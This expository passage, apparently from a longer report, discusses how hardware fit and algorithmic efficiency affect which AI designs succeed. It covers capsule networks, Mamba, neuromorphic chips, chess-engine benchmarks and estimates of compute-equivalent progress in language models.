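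On NORB, a set of images of three-dimensional objects, one network had an average error of 7.86%. Slightly shifting the training images reduced this to 4.71%, adding only a fixed filter that picked out contrast reduced it to 3.94%, and doing both reduced it to 2.53%. The best published result was 2.87%, and several other methods had errors between 5% and 6%. The same layers could therefore do worse than their rivals or better than all of them, depending on two choices about the input. Networks that differed only in their random starting weights had errors from 1.72% to 3.69%. The group made 250 training runs for this comparison, which would take about 25 days on one card at five passes through the data each.

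In 2011 the group entered a traffic-sign recognition contest. According to *My First Deep Learning System of 1991 + Deep Learning Timeline 1962-2013* (2013), a history by the group's leader, its networks did twice as well as people and six times as well as the best method that was not a neural network.

Convolutional networks became the standard in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton won the ImageNet contest, which had 1.2 million training images in 1,000 categories. The right label was missing from their network's top five guesses for 15.3% of images, compared with 26.2% for the next best entry. The network had 60 million parameters and trained for five or six days on two graphics cards. On an ordinary processor, assuming it was 40 times slower, one run would have taken about seven months. The win also depended on ImageNet, which was only three years old, and on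 new training methods, such as switching off random units. But the basic design was more than twenty years old, and earlier researchers could not have run it at that size.

Engineers had built special chips for neural networks in the 1990s, but the hardware that made the difference was the graphics card, whose price had fallen because of the huge market for video games. *Deep Learning in Neural Networks* (2014) reports that graphics cards sped up training by a factor of 50 or more, and explains that games and neural networks both depend on multiplying matrices and vectors.

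### What graphics processors do well

A graphics processor gets its speed from giving many small arithmetic units the same instruction at once. Nvidia's chips run threads, the separate strands of a program, in groups of 32. If the threads in a group take different sides of a branch (an "if" in the program), the chip runs one side while the other threads wait, and then runs the other side. In the worst case, all 32 threads need different instructions and the group runs at 1/32 of its normal speed. Many symbolic AI programs branch constantly because they decide what to do next based on each piece of data.

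Memory access is also more efficient when 32 threads read neighbouring numbers, because the chip can fetch them together. When the numbers are scattered, it fetches a block of at least 32 bytes for each one, so a thread that needs four bytes wastes seven eighths of the transfer. Cireşan's group stored their data in rows padded to multiples of 32 numbers so that the reads would line up. They also reorganised back-propagation so that each unit collected its corrections from the units above it. If each unit had instead sent its correction to all the units below, which would have been more natural, many threads would have tried to write to the same address and had to wait.

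Multiplying large matrices avoids both problems and reuses data. Multiplying two 4,096 by 4,096 matrices takes 137 billion operations and reads and writes about 100 megabytes. That is about 1,400 operations per byte, and an H100 needs 295 per byte to keep its arithmetic units busy. Multiplying one such matrix by a single column takes about one operation per byte, and following a link in a network of concepts takes even less arithmetic per byte fetched.

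Newer chips are even more specialised for matrix multiplication. The H100's 989 trillion operations a second come from circuits that only multiply small matrices of low-precision numbers. Its general-purpose circuits perform 67 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers. A design that cannot use the matrix circuits therefore loses most of the chip's speed, even when memory is not a bottleneck.

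### The hardware lottery

Hooker (2020) introduced the term "hardware lottery" for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its alternatives. She argued that such lotteries have delayed progress by making good ideas look like failures, and that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try unusual ideas.

*Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) applies her argument to language models. It warns that chips optimised for transformers could lead researchers to neglect other designs, such as text diffusion. A text diffusion model starts with a rough or masked passage and improves all of it over several rounds, instead of writing one token after another. Text diffusion is a weak example, because most such models contain a transformer, and working on many tokens at once suits a graphics processor. In 2025 Inception Labs reported that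 its diffusion model Mercury produced more than 1,000 tokens a second on an H100.

Researchers can also influence the hardware. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends that they write algorithms for new kinds of chip before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to build them. This is realistic for a method that many companies may want, but OpenCog's developers could hardly have persuaded a manufacturer to design a chip for the AtomSpace. Nvidia added matrix circuits to its chips in 2017, when neural networks were already a large market, so an early advantage in hardware can grow.

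A design may lose because it is worse or because the hardware does not suit it. Comparing training times cannot show which, but other comparisons can help. If a design gets better results than its rival from the same number of operations but takes longer to run, the hardware is holding it back. If removing the design's special mechanism improves the results, slow chips do not explain its poor performance. Developers can also rewrite the design to suit the chips, then train both designs on the same data and put equal effort into choosing their settings. Researchers have made enough of these comparisons to judge capsule networks and state-space models, at least in part.

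### Capsule networks

Sabour, Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Dynamic Routing Between Capsules*, wanted a vision network that represents how parts make up a whole. A capsule is a small group of neurons whose output is a vector, a list of numbers. The vector's length represents the probability that some object or part is in the image, and its direction represents properties such as position and angle. Each capsule predicts the output of every capsule in the layer above:

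**s_j = Σ c_ij W_ij u_i**

Here u_i is the output of lower capsule i, and W_ij is a learned matrix that turns it into a prediction for upper capsule j. The coefficients c_ij determine how much of capsule i's output goes to each upper capsule, and they add up to 1. A final step shrinks the length of s_j to below 1. The coefficients start out equal. The program then compares each prediction with the upper capsule's actual output, increases the coefficients where the two match, and repeats. In this way, the capsules for a nose and a mouth should both end up connected to the face whose position they agree on.

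In its first tests, the network made fewer errors than convolutional networks. On handwritten digits its error rate was 0.25%, against 0.39% for a convolutional network with four times as many parameters. On pairs of overlapping digits its error rate was 5.2%, against 8.1% for the convolutional network. On digits rotated or stretched in ways missing from its training data, it classified 79% correctly, against 66% for a convolutional network.

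Capsules are poorly suited to graphics processors. The digit network multiplies by 11,520 separate matrices of 8 by 16 numbers, one for each pair of capsules. For each image, it must store predictions totalling 184,320 numbers and go through them again in each round. Barham and Isard (2019) report in *Machine Learning Systems are Stuck in a Rut* that a convolutional version they worked on at Google ran reasonably well on ordinary processors, but not on graphics processors or Google's own AI chips. The best approach they found was to build it from operations that the standard software already supported, which meant copying and rearranging about a hundred times more data than necessary.

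Barham and Isard blamed the software as much as the chips. Programmers heavily optimize a few large routines, such as standard convolution, and anything else runs much more slowly. Tools that generate new routines automatically gave mixed results. After searching for an hour, one produced code that was eight times slower on an ordinary convolution, while another produced code that beat hand-written code after about 17 minutes. Nair and Jiang (2018), in *Accelerating Capsule Networks with Tensor Comprehensions*, used such a tool to make capsule training 2.2 times faster.

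Capsules also need a lot of computation on any chip. *Fast Dynamic Routing Based on Weighted Kernel Density Estimation* (2018) argued that the complexity of routing prevented their use on tasks as large as ImageNet. Transformers have a similar operation, attention, which combines vectors using weights that depend on the input. For n vectors of d numbers each, attention takes roughly n²d operations when n is large, and capsule routing takes roughly n²d². If d is 64, routing takes about 64 times as many operations.

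A lack of computing power may not be the only problem with capsule networks, because their routing also did poorly in tests at sizes researchers' hardware could handle. *Capsule Networks Need an Improved Routing Algorithm* (Paik, Kwak and Kim, 2019) compared five routing methods with making all the connections equal or random, and the simple choices often did better. *Capsule Network is Not More Robust than Convolutional Network* (Gu, Tresp and Hu, 2021) found that routing could make a network less robust to distorted images, and that simple convolutional networks could do better than capsules. The original comparison on distorted digits had therefore used a convolutional network that was far from the best of its kind.

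In *Why Capsule Neural Networks Do Not Scale*, Mitterreiter, Koch and colleagues (2023) trained 121 versions of capsule networks and found a likely reason for the failure to scale. Many capsules "died" in training: their output stayed close to zero for every image. In one network with five capsule layers, 63% of the capsules in the fourth layer were dead, and in other versions the figure reached 84%. A dead capsule does not recover, because the corrections to its weights are proportional to its output. The problem gets worse with more layers, so a faster chip would not have solved it. Connecting the capsules equally, which keeps all of them in use, gave better accuracy than routing.

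Capsule networks were poorly suited to the available hardware, but the original routing method was probably worse than its competitors anyway. The broader idea of representing parts and wholes has been tested less. Mitterreiter and colleagues mostly studied the original kind of network, and when they wrote, nobody had implemented GLOM, Hinton's 2021 proposal for representing parts and wholes without routing.

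### State-space models

State-space models had the same trouble with chips and a better outcome. Such a model reads a sequence in order and keeps a summary of fixed size, called the state:

**h_t = A h_(t−1) + B x_t**

**y_t = C h_t**

At step t, x is the input, h the state and y the output, and A, B and C are tables of numbers. Doubling the length of a text doubles the work, whereas in a transformer it quadruples the work of attention, which compares each token with all the earlier ones. But each state h depends on the one before, so a chip with thousands of arithmetic units cannot simply compute all the states at once. The LSTM, an older recurrent network that transformers largely replaced, has the same difficulty.

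Albert Gu, Karan Goel and Christopher Ré found a way around this in 2021 with a model called S4. It keeps A, B and C the same at every step, so each output is a fixed weighted sum of the earlier inputs, which a graphics processor can compute for the whole sequence in parallel. However, such a model processes every token the same way and can't retain some and ignore others based on their content. In 2023 Gu and Tri Dao introduced Mamba, in which B and C depend on the input. This ruled out the fixed sum, so they combined the steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and so on. A sequence of 1,024 steps then takes about ten rounds instead of 1,024. They also kept the states in the chip's small, fast memory. Their program ran this computation 20 to 40 times faster than a standard implementation.

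Mamba still made little use of the matrix circuits. For Mamba-2, in 2024, Dao and Gu adapted the mathematics of the model to the chip, as well as the program. They restricted A so that a single number could replace each table. They could then do most of the work as matrix products, which made the central step two to eight times faster and left room for a much larger state.

Roger Waleffe and colleagues at Nvidia then ran the kind of comparison that capsules never had, training transformers and Mamba models with 8 billion parameters on the same data, up to 3.5 trillion tokens. The pure Mamba-2 model matched or beat the transformer on many tasks, but did worse at copying text from its input or learning from examples in it. A hybrid in which 7% of the layers used attention beat the transformer on all twelve standard tasks, by 2.65 points on average. In 2025 Nvidia and IBM both released language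 models that combine Mamba-2 with attention.

Hardware had clearly held back the older state-space models, since rewriting them for the chips made them competitive. But a faster chip would not fix the trouble state-space models have with copying text, because a state of fixed size cannot hold every word of a text that keeps getting longer.

### Neuromorphic chips

Some engineers have tried changing the chip instead of the design. A neuromorphic chip has many small cores with their own memory, and most of them work only when a signal, or spike, arrives. This should suit networks with few active units and scattered connections. Hala Point, the largest such system Intel has announced, dates from 2024 and contains 1,152 of its Loihi 2 chips. It can hold 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses, about a fifth of the synapses in Porter's rat cortex, and it uses at most 2,600 watts. Intel gives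 its peak speed as 380 trillion synapse operations a second, while Porter expected 3.8 billion scattered updates a second from his 24 servers.

Published tests are much smaller. In 2024 Svea Marie Meyer and colleagues ran a state-space model on Loihi 2 and on one of Nvidia's small Jetson computers. When the input arrived one item at a time, Loihi 2 was 75 times faster than the Jetson and used a thousandth of the energy. When the whole sequence was available in advance, the Jetson did better, because it could use the parallel form of the model. How well a design performs on a given chip can therefore depend on whether it has to work in real time.

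In 2025 Steven Abreu and colleagues adapted a language model with 370 million parameters to Loihi 2. They reported preliminary results in which it ran up to three times as fast as transformers on a small graphics processor and used half the energy. The model avoids ordinary matrix multiplication, so they too had chosen a design to fit their chip.

Up to 2026, neuromorphic chips have mostly run small models that researchers had already trained on graphics processors. This is useful for hearing aids, sensors and robots with little power to spare, but it is poor evidence about designs that would have to learn on such a chip from the start. A large model trained from scratch on neuromorphic hardware, and compared with a transformer on the same data, would be much better evidence, but public results of that kind are hard to find.

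There is even less evidence for networks of concepts like OpenCog's. Nobody has shown that spreading activation gets better answers than a transformer from the same number of operations, or that it would if scattered memory reads were faster. A scaling test of Hyperon would help if it recorded answer quality as well as running time. If answers improved steadily with network size but running time became impractical, there would be a good case for building or renting better hardware. If answers stopped improving on networks that already fit on an ordinary server, a special chip would only produce the same answers sooner.

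## How much less computation better algorithms need

A team that cannot afford a faster machine may still be able to run its design if it finds an algorithm that does the same job with less computation. The reduction is sometimes enormous. In the travelling salesman problem, a program looks for the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Twenty cities allow about 6 × 10^16 round trips, so a machine that checked a billion a second would need almost two years to try them all. *Complexity no Bar to AI*, an essay on the writer Gwern Branwen's website, reports that by 2007, programs that accepted a nearly shortest trip had found one through 1,904,711 cities that was within 0.0474% of the shortest possible.

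Savings in AI are usually smaller and harder to measure. Researchers usually express them as compute-equivalent gains. Suppose an old training method reaches 70% on a test after 10^21 FLOP, and a new one reaches 70% after 2.5 × 10^20 FLOP. The gain is 4, since the new method needs a quarter of the computation. If the gain is the same at every scale, a laboratory that uses 10^21 FLOP with the new method gets a result that would have taken 4 × 10^21 FLOP with the old one. Many researchers call this larger amount "effective compute".

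The gain can depend heavily on the score at which the two methods are compared. If the old method never gets above 75%, however long it trains, the new method's gain is infinite at 80% but may be only a factor of 2 at 60%.

### Old chess programs on new machines

Moravec thought that chess programs had improved mostly because machines became faster. Chess is good for checking this because many old programs still run and every game has a clear result. Christiano (2021), in *How much chess engine progress is about adapting to bigger computers?*, offered prizes of up to $10,000 for an experiment that would separate the gains from better software, from bigger computers, and from software that is merely better suited to bigger computers.

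He proposed two matches. In one, an old program plays on the kind of machine its programmers had used, and the new program gets less and less computing power until the two are even. In the other, the new program plays on a modern machine, and the old program gets more and more power until it catches up. The new program might need only 1% of the old computer's power in the first match, a 100-fold gain, while the old program might need 10,000 times the new program's power in the second. The 100-fold gain measures improvement at the task the old program was written for, while the 10,000-fold gain also includes adaptation to larger machines.

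*Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* (Hippke, 2021) reports several matches between chess programs. It measures strength on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead means that the stronger player should score about ten times as many points as the weaker. Stockfish 3, from 2013, needed about 32 times as much computation as Stockfish 13, from 2021, to play equally well. Over the same eight years, processors available for under $1,000 became about eight times as fast.

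The older version gained 189 points from that eightfold increase. The two versions are 379 points apart on a rating list covering many programs, so hardware would account for half of the progress. Stockfish's developers, who play versions against each other, found a gap of 631 points, which reduces hardware's share to 30%. Hippke tested only games of half a minute or less.

He then went back to Rebel 6, one of the strongest programs of the mid-1990s. On a Pentium 90, a typical PC of the time, it examined about 90,000 positions per move and had a rating of 2,415. On a modern server it examined nearly 200 times as many, and in 1,911 games against Stockfish 13 it drew 18 and lost the rest. This put it 941 (±63) points behind Stockfish, at a rating of 2,689, so the faster machine had added 274 points. The gap between Rebel on the Pentium and Stockfish on the server was 1,215 points, so Hippke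 attributed 23% of the progress to hardware and 77% to algorithms.

This division depends on which program runs on the faster machine. Hippke also found that Stockfish 13 could match Rebel while examining 800 times fewer positions, about 20,000 per move. Increasing that to the server's full speed raised Stockfish's rating by about 941 points, far more than the same machine raised Rebel's. If Stockfish could examine 90,000 positions per move on a Pentium, its rating there would be roughly 2,900. Better software would then have added about 485 points on the old machine, and faster hardware 274 points to the old program. The remaining 456 points would require both. This calculation is rough because it combines different rating lists, and because Stockfish 13 evaluates positions with a small neural network that would have run slowly on a Pentium. But it suggests that Christiano's third cause,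 adaptation to bigger machines, was about as important as the other two.

Only part of the gain came from the neural network. In *The future of computer chess*, a 2025 discussion on the TalkChess forum, users compared Fruit 2.1, a strong program from 2005, with a 2020 version of Stockfish that didn't yet have a neural network. Both ran on 2020 hardware, and Fruit lost heavily even with 1,000 times as much time. The report is informal, but it fits Hippke's finding that each doubling of speed helps a program less than the one before.

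### Image recognition and language models up to 2023

Hernandez and Brown (2020), then at OpenAI, made the first well-known measurement for neural networks. They used AlexNet, which won the ImageNet contest in 2012, as their standard. According to Epoch AI's *Revisiting algorithmic progress*, they rebuilt 15 popular open-source models and found that by 2019 the best of them needed 44 times less computation to reach AlexNet's accuracy. The graphics cards that had trained AlexNet in five or six days could have trained the best 2019 model to the same accuracy in about three hours, if it used them equally well. The required computation halved about every 16 months. Chips that doubled in speed every two years would have become only 11 times faster over the same seven years.

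The estimate depends on the level of performance that models are required to reach. Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI, points out that an easy standard makes algorithms look less important, because old models need only a little more computation to meet it. If the standard is hard, old models may never meet it, and algorithms receive almost all the credit. *Challenges around definitions of algorithmic progress* (2024) reports that the estimated halving time can vary tenfold depending on the level chosen.

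Statistical models avoid having to choose a level. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, started from a formula for a language model's loss, its average error in predicting the next token:

**loss = E + A ÷ (N × q_N)^α + B ÷ (D × q_D)^β**

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of tokens in the training data. E is the error that no model can avoid, and A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the results. The multipliers q_N and q_D represent the quality of the methods, and the researchers assumed that both grow exponentially with time. If q_D doubles, the same model can reach the same error with half as many tokens.

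When fitted to models from 2012 to 2023, the formula implied that the computation needed to reach a given loss fell by a factor of about three each year, halving every eight months. The total gain over the period is usually given as about 22,000-fold, which averages about 2.5 times a year over eleven years. A gain of three times a year would have totaled 177,000-fold. A later calculation with updated data gave a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 64 times for the yearly gain.

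### Whether better laboratories train bigger models

The formula treats all laboratories in a given year as having equally good methods. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, showed how this could distort the result. Laboratories decide how large a model to train after seeing how well their methods work in small experiments. If those with the best methods can lead the field with modest training runs, while the others make up for weaker methods with more data, extra data will seem less useful than it is. The formula will then overestimate the effect of time, which it uses as a proxy for better algorithms.

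The estimate of algorithmic progress can also be too low. This happens if the laboratories with the best methods also have the most data, because the formula then attributes gains from the methods to the data. Whitfill simulated both cases with the real dataset sizes and dates from the 2024 study and a true rate of progress of 45% a year. The estimate was 93% when the correlation between data and quality of methods was −0.5, and 16.5% when it was +0.5. The exact sizes of the errors depend on assumptions that Whitfill chose.

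One comparison suggests that the 2024 figure is too high. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed and change only the amount of data give a β of about 0.37, while the 2024 study estimated about 0.04. The estimated rate of progress has β in its denominator, so it might be nine times too high. The halving time would then be six years instead of eight months, and the yearly gain only about 1.1. Whitfill presented this as a first guess, since β could differ between the studies for many other reasons, and the 2024 study attributed the difference to the size of the models in its data. Even so, the comparison shows that the data alone can rule out very little. Researchers could avoid the problem by training models with old and new methods at sizes they choose, but this is expensive for large models.

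### Estimates from 2025 and 2026

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, avoided part of the problem by comparing models that share a recipe. They first placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks, the standard tests for AI systems. They then assumed that

**C = k × log F + b**

where C is a model's capability and F the computation used to train it. The slope k measures how much extra computation helps, and b the quality of the algorithms and data. To find k, they compared large and small models within three generations of Meta's Llama, since all the models in a generation use the same methods. The average was 0.168. With that slope, b rose by 0.297 a year among the most capable models, so the computation needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6 a year.

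The slope came from only twelve models. Llama 2 alone would give a factor of about 4 a year and Llama 3.1 about 20, and the uncertainty across the three generations runs from 1 to 50. When the team estimated the slope from every model with known training compute, the result dropped to 2.7, but a simple regression on the same data gave 20. The central figure of 6 is therefore one of several reasonable choices, and the data don't strongly support it.

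Catch-up progress is the fall in the computation needed for a capability once some system has it. It is likely to be fast, because later developers know that the goal is reachable and can train smaller models on the output of the system that reached it first. Progress at the frontier is harder to define, because it depends on how well the old methods would have done if someone had scaled them up.

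Aaron Scher (2025), in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, measured catch-up for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI. For each of a series of score levels on an index that averages ten benchmarks, he listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached the level with less training computation than any earlier model had. He then fitted a line to the computation those models used. The median rate across the levels was a 16-fold reduction a year. An average weighted towards the levels he trusted was 57-fold, which he rounded to 60.

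Many of the lines are based on only a few models, and the individual rates range from 2 to about 30,000 a year. The steepest line begins with xAI's Grok 3. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which reached the same level with far less computation, but AI training had not become ten times more efficient in that week. A critic suspected that Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B, both trained with a great deal of computation for their ability, caused the high result. Without them, the average fell to 44 but the median stayed at 16, so the median is the safer figure. Scher's overall estimate was 20, with an 80% chance that the true value lies between 2 and 200.

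The same critic pointed out that newer models also get more training aimed at benchmarks, and that reasoning models do much of their computation when they answer, which the training totals leave out. One of Scher's own examples shows the second problem. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B, released seven and a half months after the much larger Qwen2.5-72B, outscored it with about a tenth of the training computation. But it cost more to use, because it wrote many more tokens before each answer. A company that trains a model once and runs it for millions of people may therefore not save money.

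Scher and the critic still made similar predictions. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp scored 65.9 on the index in September 2025 after an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training. Scher predicted that a year later some model would reach 65 with about 1.9 × 10^23 FLOP, a twentieth as much. The critic predicted 3 × 10^23, about a thirteenth. That year is now over, but Artificial Analysis, the company which runs the index, has revised its tests, so a fair check would have to use the old ones.

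*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) compares the eight-month halving time with two other figures. One is a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year. The other comes from a study of what users pay, which found that prices for a given level of performance fell about threefold a year among open models, after allowing for cheaper hardware. The agreement between the halving time and the price figure is weaker evidence than it seems, because the first concerns training a model and the second concerns running one.

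In 2026 Anson Ho, who led both of the Ho studies, reviewed the evidence in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. His best guess was that better algorithms reduce the computation needed by a factor of 10 each year, with an 80% chance that the true factor lies between 2 and 50. He added that his guess might change from day to day. The published estimates, including their error bars, ranged from about 1.1 to 300. None fully captured improvements in post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions or to reason, because companies publish little about the computation it takes.

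### How much of the gain is better data

Ho also found his own estimate hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart, so if efficiency improves 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 should be about a million times more efficient, but their designs do not look different enough for that. This may be partly because some improvements help more in larger training runs, so the measured gain grows as laboratories scale up.

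The other part is probably data. In *Most algorithmic progress is data progress*, Beren Millidge argues that newer models do better largely because developers have replaced raw web pages with carefully chosen or specially written text. He suspects that Llama 2 retains more information than the newer Qwen3 about obscure forum posts from 2008 and kinds of internet spam. No benchmark tests for this, so leaving it out doesn't lower the newer model's scores. On this view, part of the measured gain comes from no longer learning useless things, and the gain would be smaller for a system that had to retain everything the older one did.

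Training on another model's output can save even more computation. Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, which kept 97% of the ability of the language model BERT with 3% of the training computation, a more than 30-fold saving. But this figure leaves out the computation used to train BERT, whose output DistilBERT needed to learn from.

### What the estimates imply over five years

The differences between these yearly rates compound quickly. The table starts from a training run of 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025. It shows how long one H100, at 40% of its peak speed, would take to produce an equally capable model five years later. The first row uses the threefold rate with Whitfill's ninefold correction.

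| Reduction per year | Reduction over five years | Time on one H100 |
|---|---|---|
| about 1.1 | about 1.8 | 4,300 years |
| 3 | 243 | 33 years |
| 6 | about 7,800 | 1 year |
| 10 | 100,000 | 29 days |
| 16 | about a million | 3 days |
| 60 | about 780 million | 5 minutes |

If the computation needed fell by a factor of 3 each year, repeating the run would still take a small company with a hundred chips about four months. If it fell by a factor of 16, a student could do it over a long weekend. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites a range of 3 to 60 because governments that wanted to limit AI by capping the size of training runs would have to keep lowering the cap, and would eventually have to monitor individual graphics cards.

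The last row is hard to believe. Scher's data cover about two years, when developers were adopting reasoning and starting to train small models on the output of large ones, and each of these changes can happen only once. A rate of 60 might hold for a year or two without lasting five. The first row is hard to believe too. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b used about as much training computation as GPT-3 did five years earlier and does substantially better on a standard test of knowledge, which implies a gain of 2 to 5 times a year. The evidence best fits a rate of several times a year, with catch-up faster than progress at the frontier.

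### Cheaper capabilities and cheaper experiments

All these figures are good evidence that the computation needed for a known capability falls over time. They provide very little evidence that designs nobody has run at a useful size are becoming practical to test at the same rate. Goertzel relied on something like that second inference when he told Mahoney that better algorithms could make up for a lack of hardware.

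Much of the catch-up gain is unavailable to such a design. A small language model can learn from a larger one, but a design meant to do something no current system can do has no existing model to learn from. Better training text is easier to share between designs. A state-space model like Mamba can use the same text as a transformer, so it benefits almost as much. OpenCog's AtomSpace would gain nothing from better text until its developers had a good way to turn text into nodes and links.

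Designs that depend on searching graphs or proving theorems can use algorithms from general computer science instead, but progress there seems to have slowed. *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve* (2021) groups algorithms into families by the problem they solve. In the 1970s researchers discovered 23 new families and found faster algorithms for 34% of the existing ones. Both figures fell in later decades, perhaps because some algorithms were already as fast as theory allows, or because the easy improvements had already been found.

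Finding a better algorithm can also take a lot of computing power, even if running the algorithm takes very little. A commenter on Christiano's post gave an example from the board game Go. On a single processor core, with almost no searching ahead, KataGo can play at a strong amateur level that older programs could not reach on large clusters. But its strength comes from a neural network that trained by playing huge numbers of games against itself. Computers from twenty years earlier might have run the finished program slowly, but training it on them would have been impractical.

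Another commenter, in the discussion of *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now*, argued more generally that matches between old and new programs cannot show what researchers would have discovered if computing power had never become cheaper. The commenter thought most of the clever new algorithms would not exist, because researchers would have spent their time on small hand-made improvements and could not have done the trial and error behind the larger ones. That is probably too strong for chess, where programmers found many improvements on ordinary PCs. It fits neural networks better, since Cireşan's group needed hundreds of training runs to learn which choices mattered.

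Better algorithms have made some kinds of design testable. AlexNot's program search, for example, runs on an ordinary desktop computer. To show that this happens generally, someone would have to count the operations in a useful trial of several designs that once needed too much computation to test, using the best methods of each period. Published counts of that kind are rare, and the figures for language models cannot replace them.

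Progress in the leading design can make a rival harder to test fairly. Suppose an unusual architecture was as efficient as a transformer in 2023, and transformers have since improved sixfold a year in ways the other design cannot use. By 2026, developers of the rival design would need about 216 times as much computation as a transformer team to get the same result. A small laboratory's design would then lose badly, even if the original idea was as good as the transformer and had just had fewer people working on it.

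## Whether small tests show which design is better

A team with one small machine usually compares two designs at a size the machine can run and keeps the better one. The result carries over to a larger machine only if that design keeps its lead as both grow. Many estimates of algorithmic progress are based on the assumption that it does, because they treat each new method as a fixed reduction in the computation needed. Experiments from 2025 suggest that some of the most important reductions for language models became larger as training runs grew, and that others may become smaller.

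### How a gain can depend on scale

A language model's loss falls as its developers spend more training computation, C, but never below the unavoidable error, E. The part of the loss above E is the reducible loss. Over a wide range it follows a simple curve, so an old method and a new one might give

**old method: loss − E = a₁C^(−α₁)**

**new method: loss − E = a₂C^(−α₂)**

Here a₁ and a₂ set the height of each curve, and α₁ and α₂ how quickly it falls. Suppose the old method uses C and the new one reaches the same loss with C ÷ f, so that f is the compute-equivalent gain. Then a₁C^(−α₁) = a₂(C ÷ f)^(−α₂), and solving for f gives

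**f = (a₁ ÷ a₂)^(1/α₂) × C^(1 − α₁/α₂)**

If α₁ and α₂ are equal, C drops out and the gain is the same at every scale, so one small test is enough to measure it. If α₁/α₂ is 0.8, the improvement is scale-dependent and the gain grows as C^0.2, so a million times more computation makes it about 16 times larger. If the new method's loss falls more slowly than the old one's, the exponent is negative and the gain shrinks as C increases.

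A design that is better at large scale can therefore do worse in a small test. Suppose that α₁/α₂ is again 0.8, but the new design is half as efficient as the old one at 10^15 FLOP. The two break even at about 3 × 10^16 FLOP, and at 10^21 FLOP the new design needs an eighth of the old one's computation. A team limited to 10^15 FLOP per run would have dropped the new design.

### From the LSTM to the Transformer

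*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) looks for such effects in the history of language models. It investigates which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain that Ho and colleagues estimated for 2012 to 2023.

The researchers began with a Transformer of 3.6 million parameters, swapped its components for older ones one at a time, and retuned the learning rate for each version. They then compared how much computation each version needed to reach a loss of 5.3. A newer activation function, the formula that determines each unit's response, reduced the computation by a factor of 1.17. A newer way of marking the order of the tokens reduced it by a factor of 1.44, and AdamW, the usual training method, by 1.67 compared with a simpler one. Changing how and where the network rescales its numbers between layers gave the largest single reduction, a factor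 of 1.87. Different schedules for lowering the learning rate made almost no difference.

These gains did not multiply. If they had, returning four components to their older forms would have reduced efficiency by a factor of 3.55, but the actual factor was only 1.33. Multiplying all the individual gains, including the gain from replacing the LSTM, gave a prediction that the modern Transformer would be 21.7 times as efficient as an LSTM, but the measured figure was 7.9. The team compares this to putting a Model T engine into a modern car. The car might run worse than the Model T did because its other parts don't suit the engine, and a tester would then overestimate how much engines had improved. Changing one part at a time can mislead in the same way at any scale.

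To compare the designs across sizes, the team trained Transformers of about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million on the same web text. The reducible loss fell as C^(−0.093) for the modern Transformer, C^(−0.089) for the one with older components, and C^(−0.067) for the LSTM. The Transformer's lead over the LSTM therefore grew as the target loss fell, from 7.9 times at a loss of 5.3 to 29 times at 4.4.

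Even the figure of 29 probably relies on some extrapolation. On the fitted curve, an LSTM needs roughly 8 × 10^17 FLOP to reach a loss of 4.4, but the largest LSTM in the study trained on 40 tokens per parameter, or about 10^17 FLOP at six operations per parameter per token.

The team then extended the curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which they took as the scale of a notable training run in 2023. They estimated a 3,360-fold total gain since the LSTM at that scale.

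| Comparison | Gain | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Single newer components | 1.0 to 1.9 | Small training runs |
| Four newer components together | 1.3 | Curves fitted to small runs |
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, loss of 5.3 | 7.9 | Curves fitted to small runs |
| Modern Transformer over LSTM, loss of 4.4 | 29 | Fitted curves, probably extended for the LSTM |
| Transformer over LSTM at 2017 scale | 77 | Extrapolation |
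| All changes together at 2023 scale | 3,360 | Extrapolation, with one estimate from other papers |

The move from the LSTM to the Transformer contributes a factor of 352 to the last figure, a better balance between parameters and training data contributes 3.7, and everything else contributes 2.6. Because these factors multiply, the team compared their logarithms. By that measure, the first two changes, which are scale-dependent, account for 88% of the gain.

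The most relevant figure for a small team is the one at the bottom of the range, 10^16 FLOP, where Gundlach and colleagues estimate a total gain of only about 20-fold. Hardware that doubles in efficiency every two years improves 32-fold in a decade, so at that scale better chips may have helped more than better algorithms.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on which method new models are compared with. The team imagined a series of ever larger Transformers that all use mixture-of-experts, in which a model such as Kimi K2 uses only some of its parameters for each token. The team assumed that mixture-of-experts makes a Transformer twice as efficient at every size, so the efficiency of these models doesn't grow relative to an ordinary Transformer, but it grows by about 63% a year relative to an LSTM. Yearly progress measured against an old method can therefore come entirely from bigger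 training runs, with no new inventions.

### Kaplan's rule and Chinchilla's

Small experiments led the field to the wrong answer on the second scale-dependent change, the better balance between parameters and data. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI trained many small language models and worked out how to divide additional computation between the two. They concluded that most of it should go into parameters. With ten times as much computation, a developer would make the model about 5.4 times as large and use only 1.9 times as much text.

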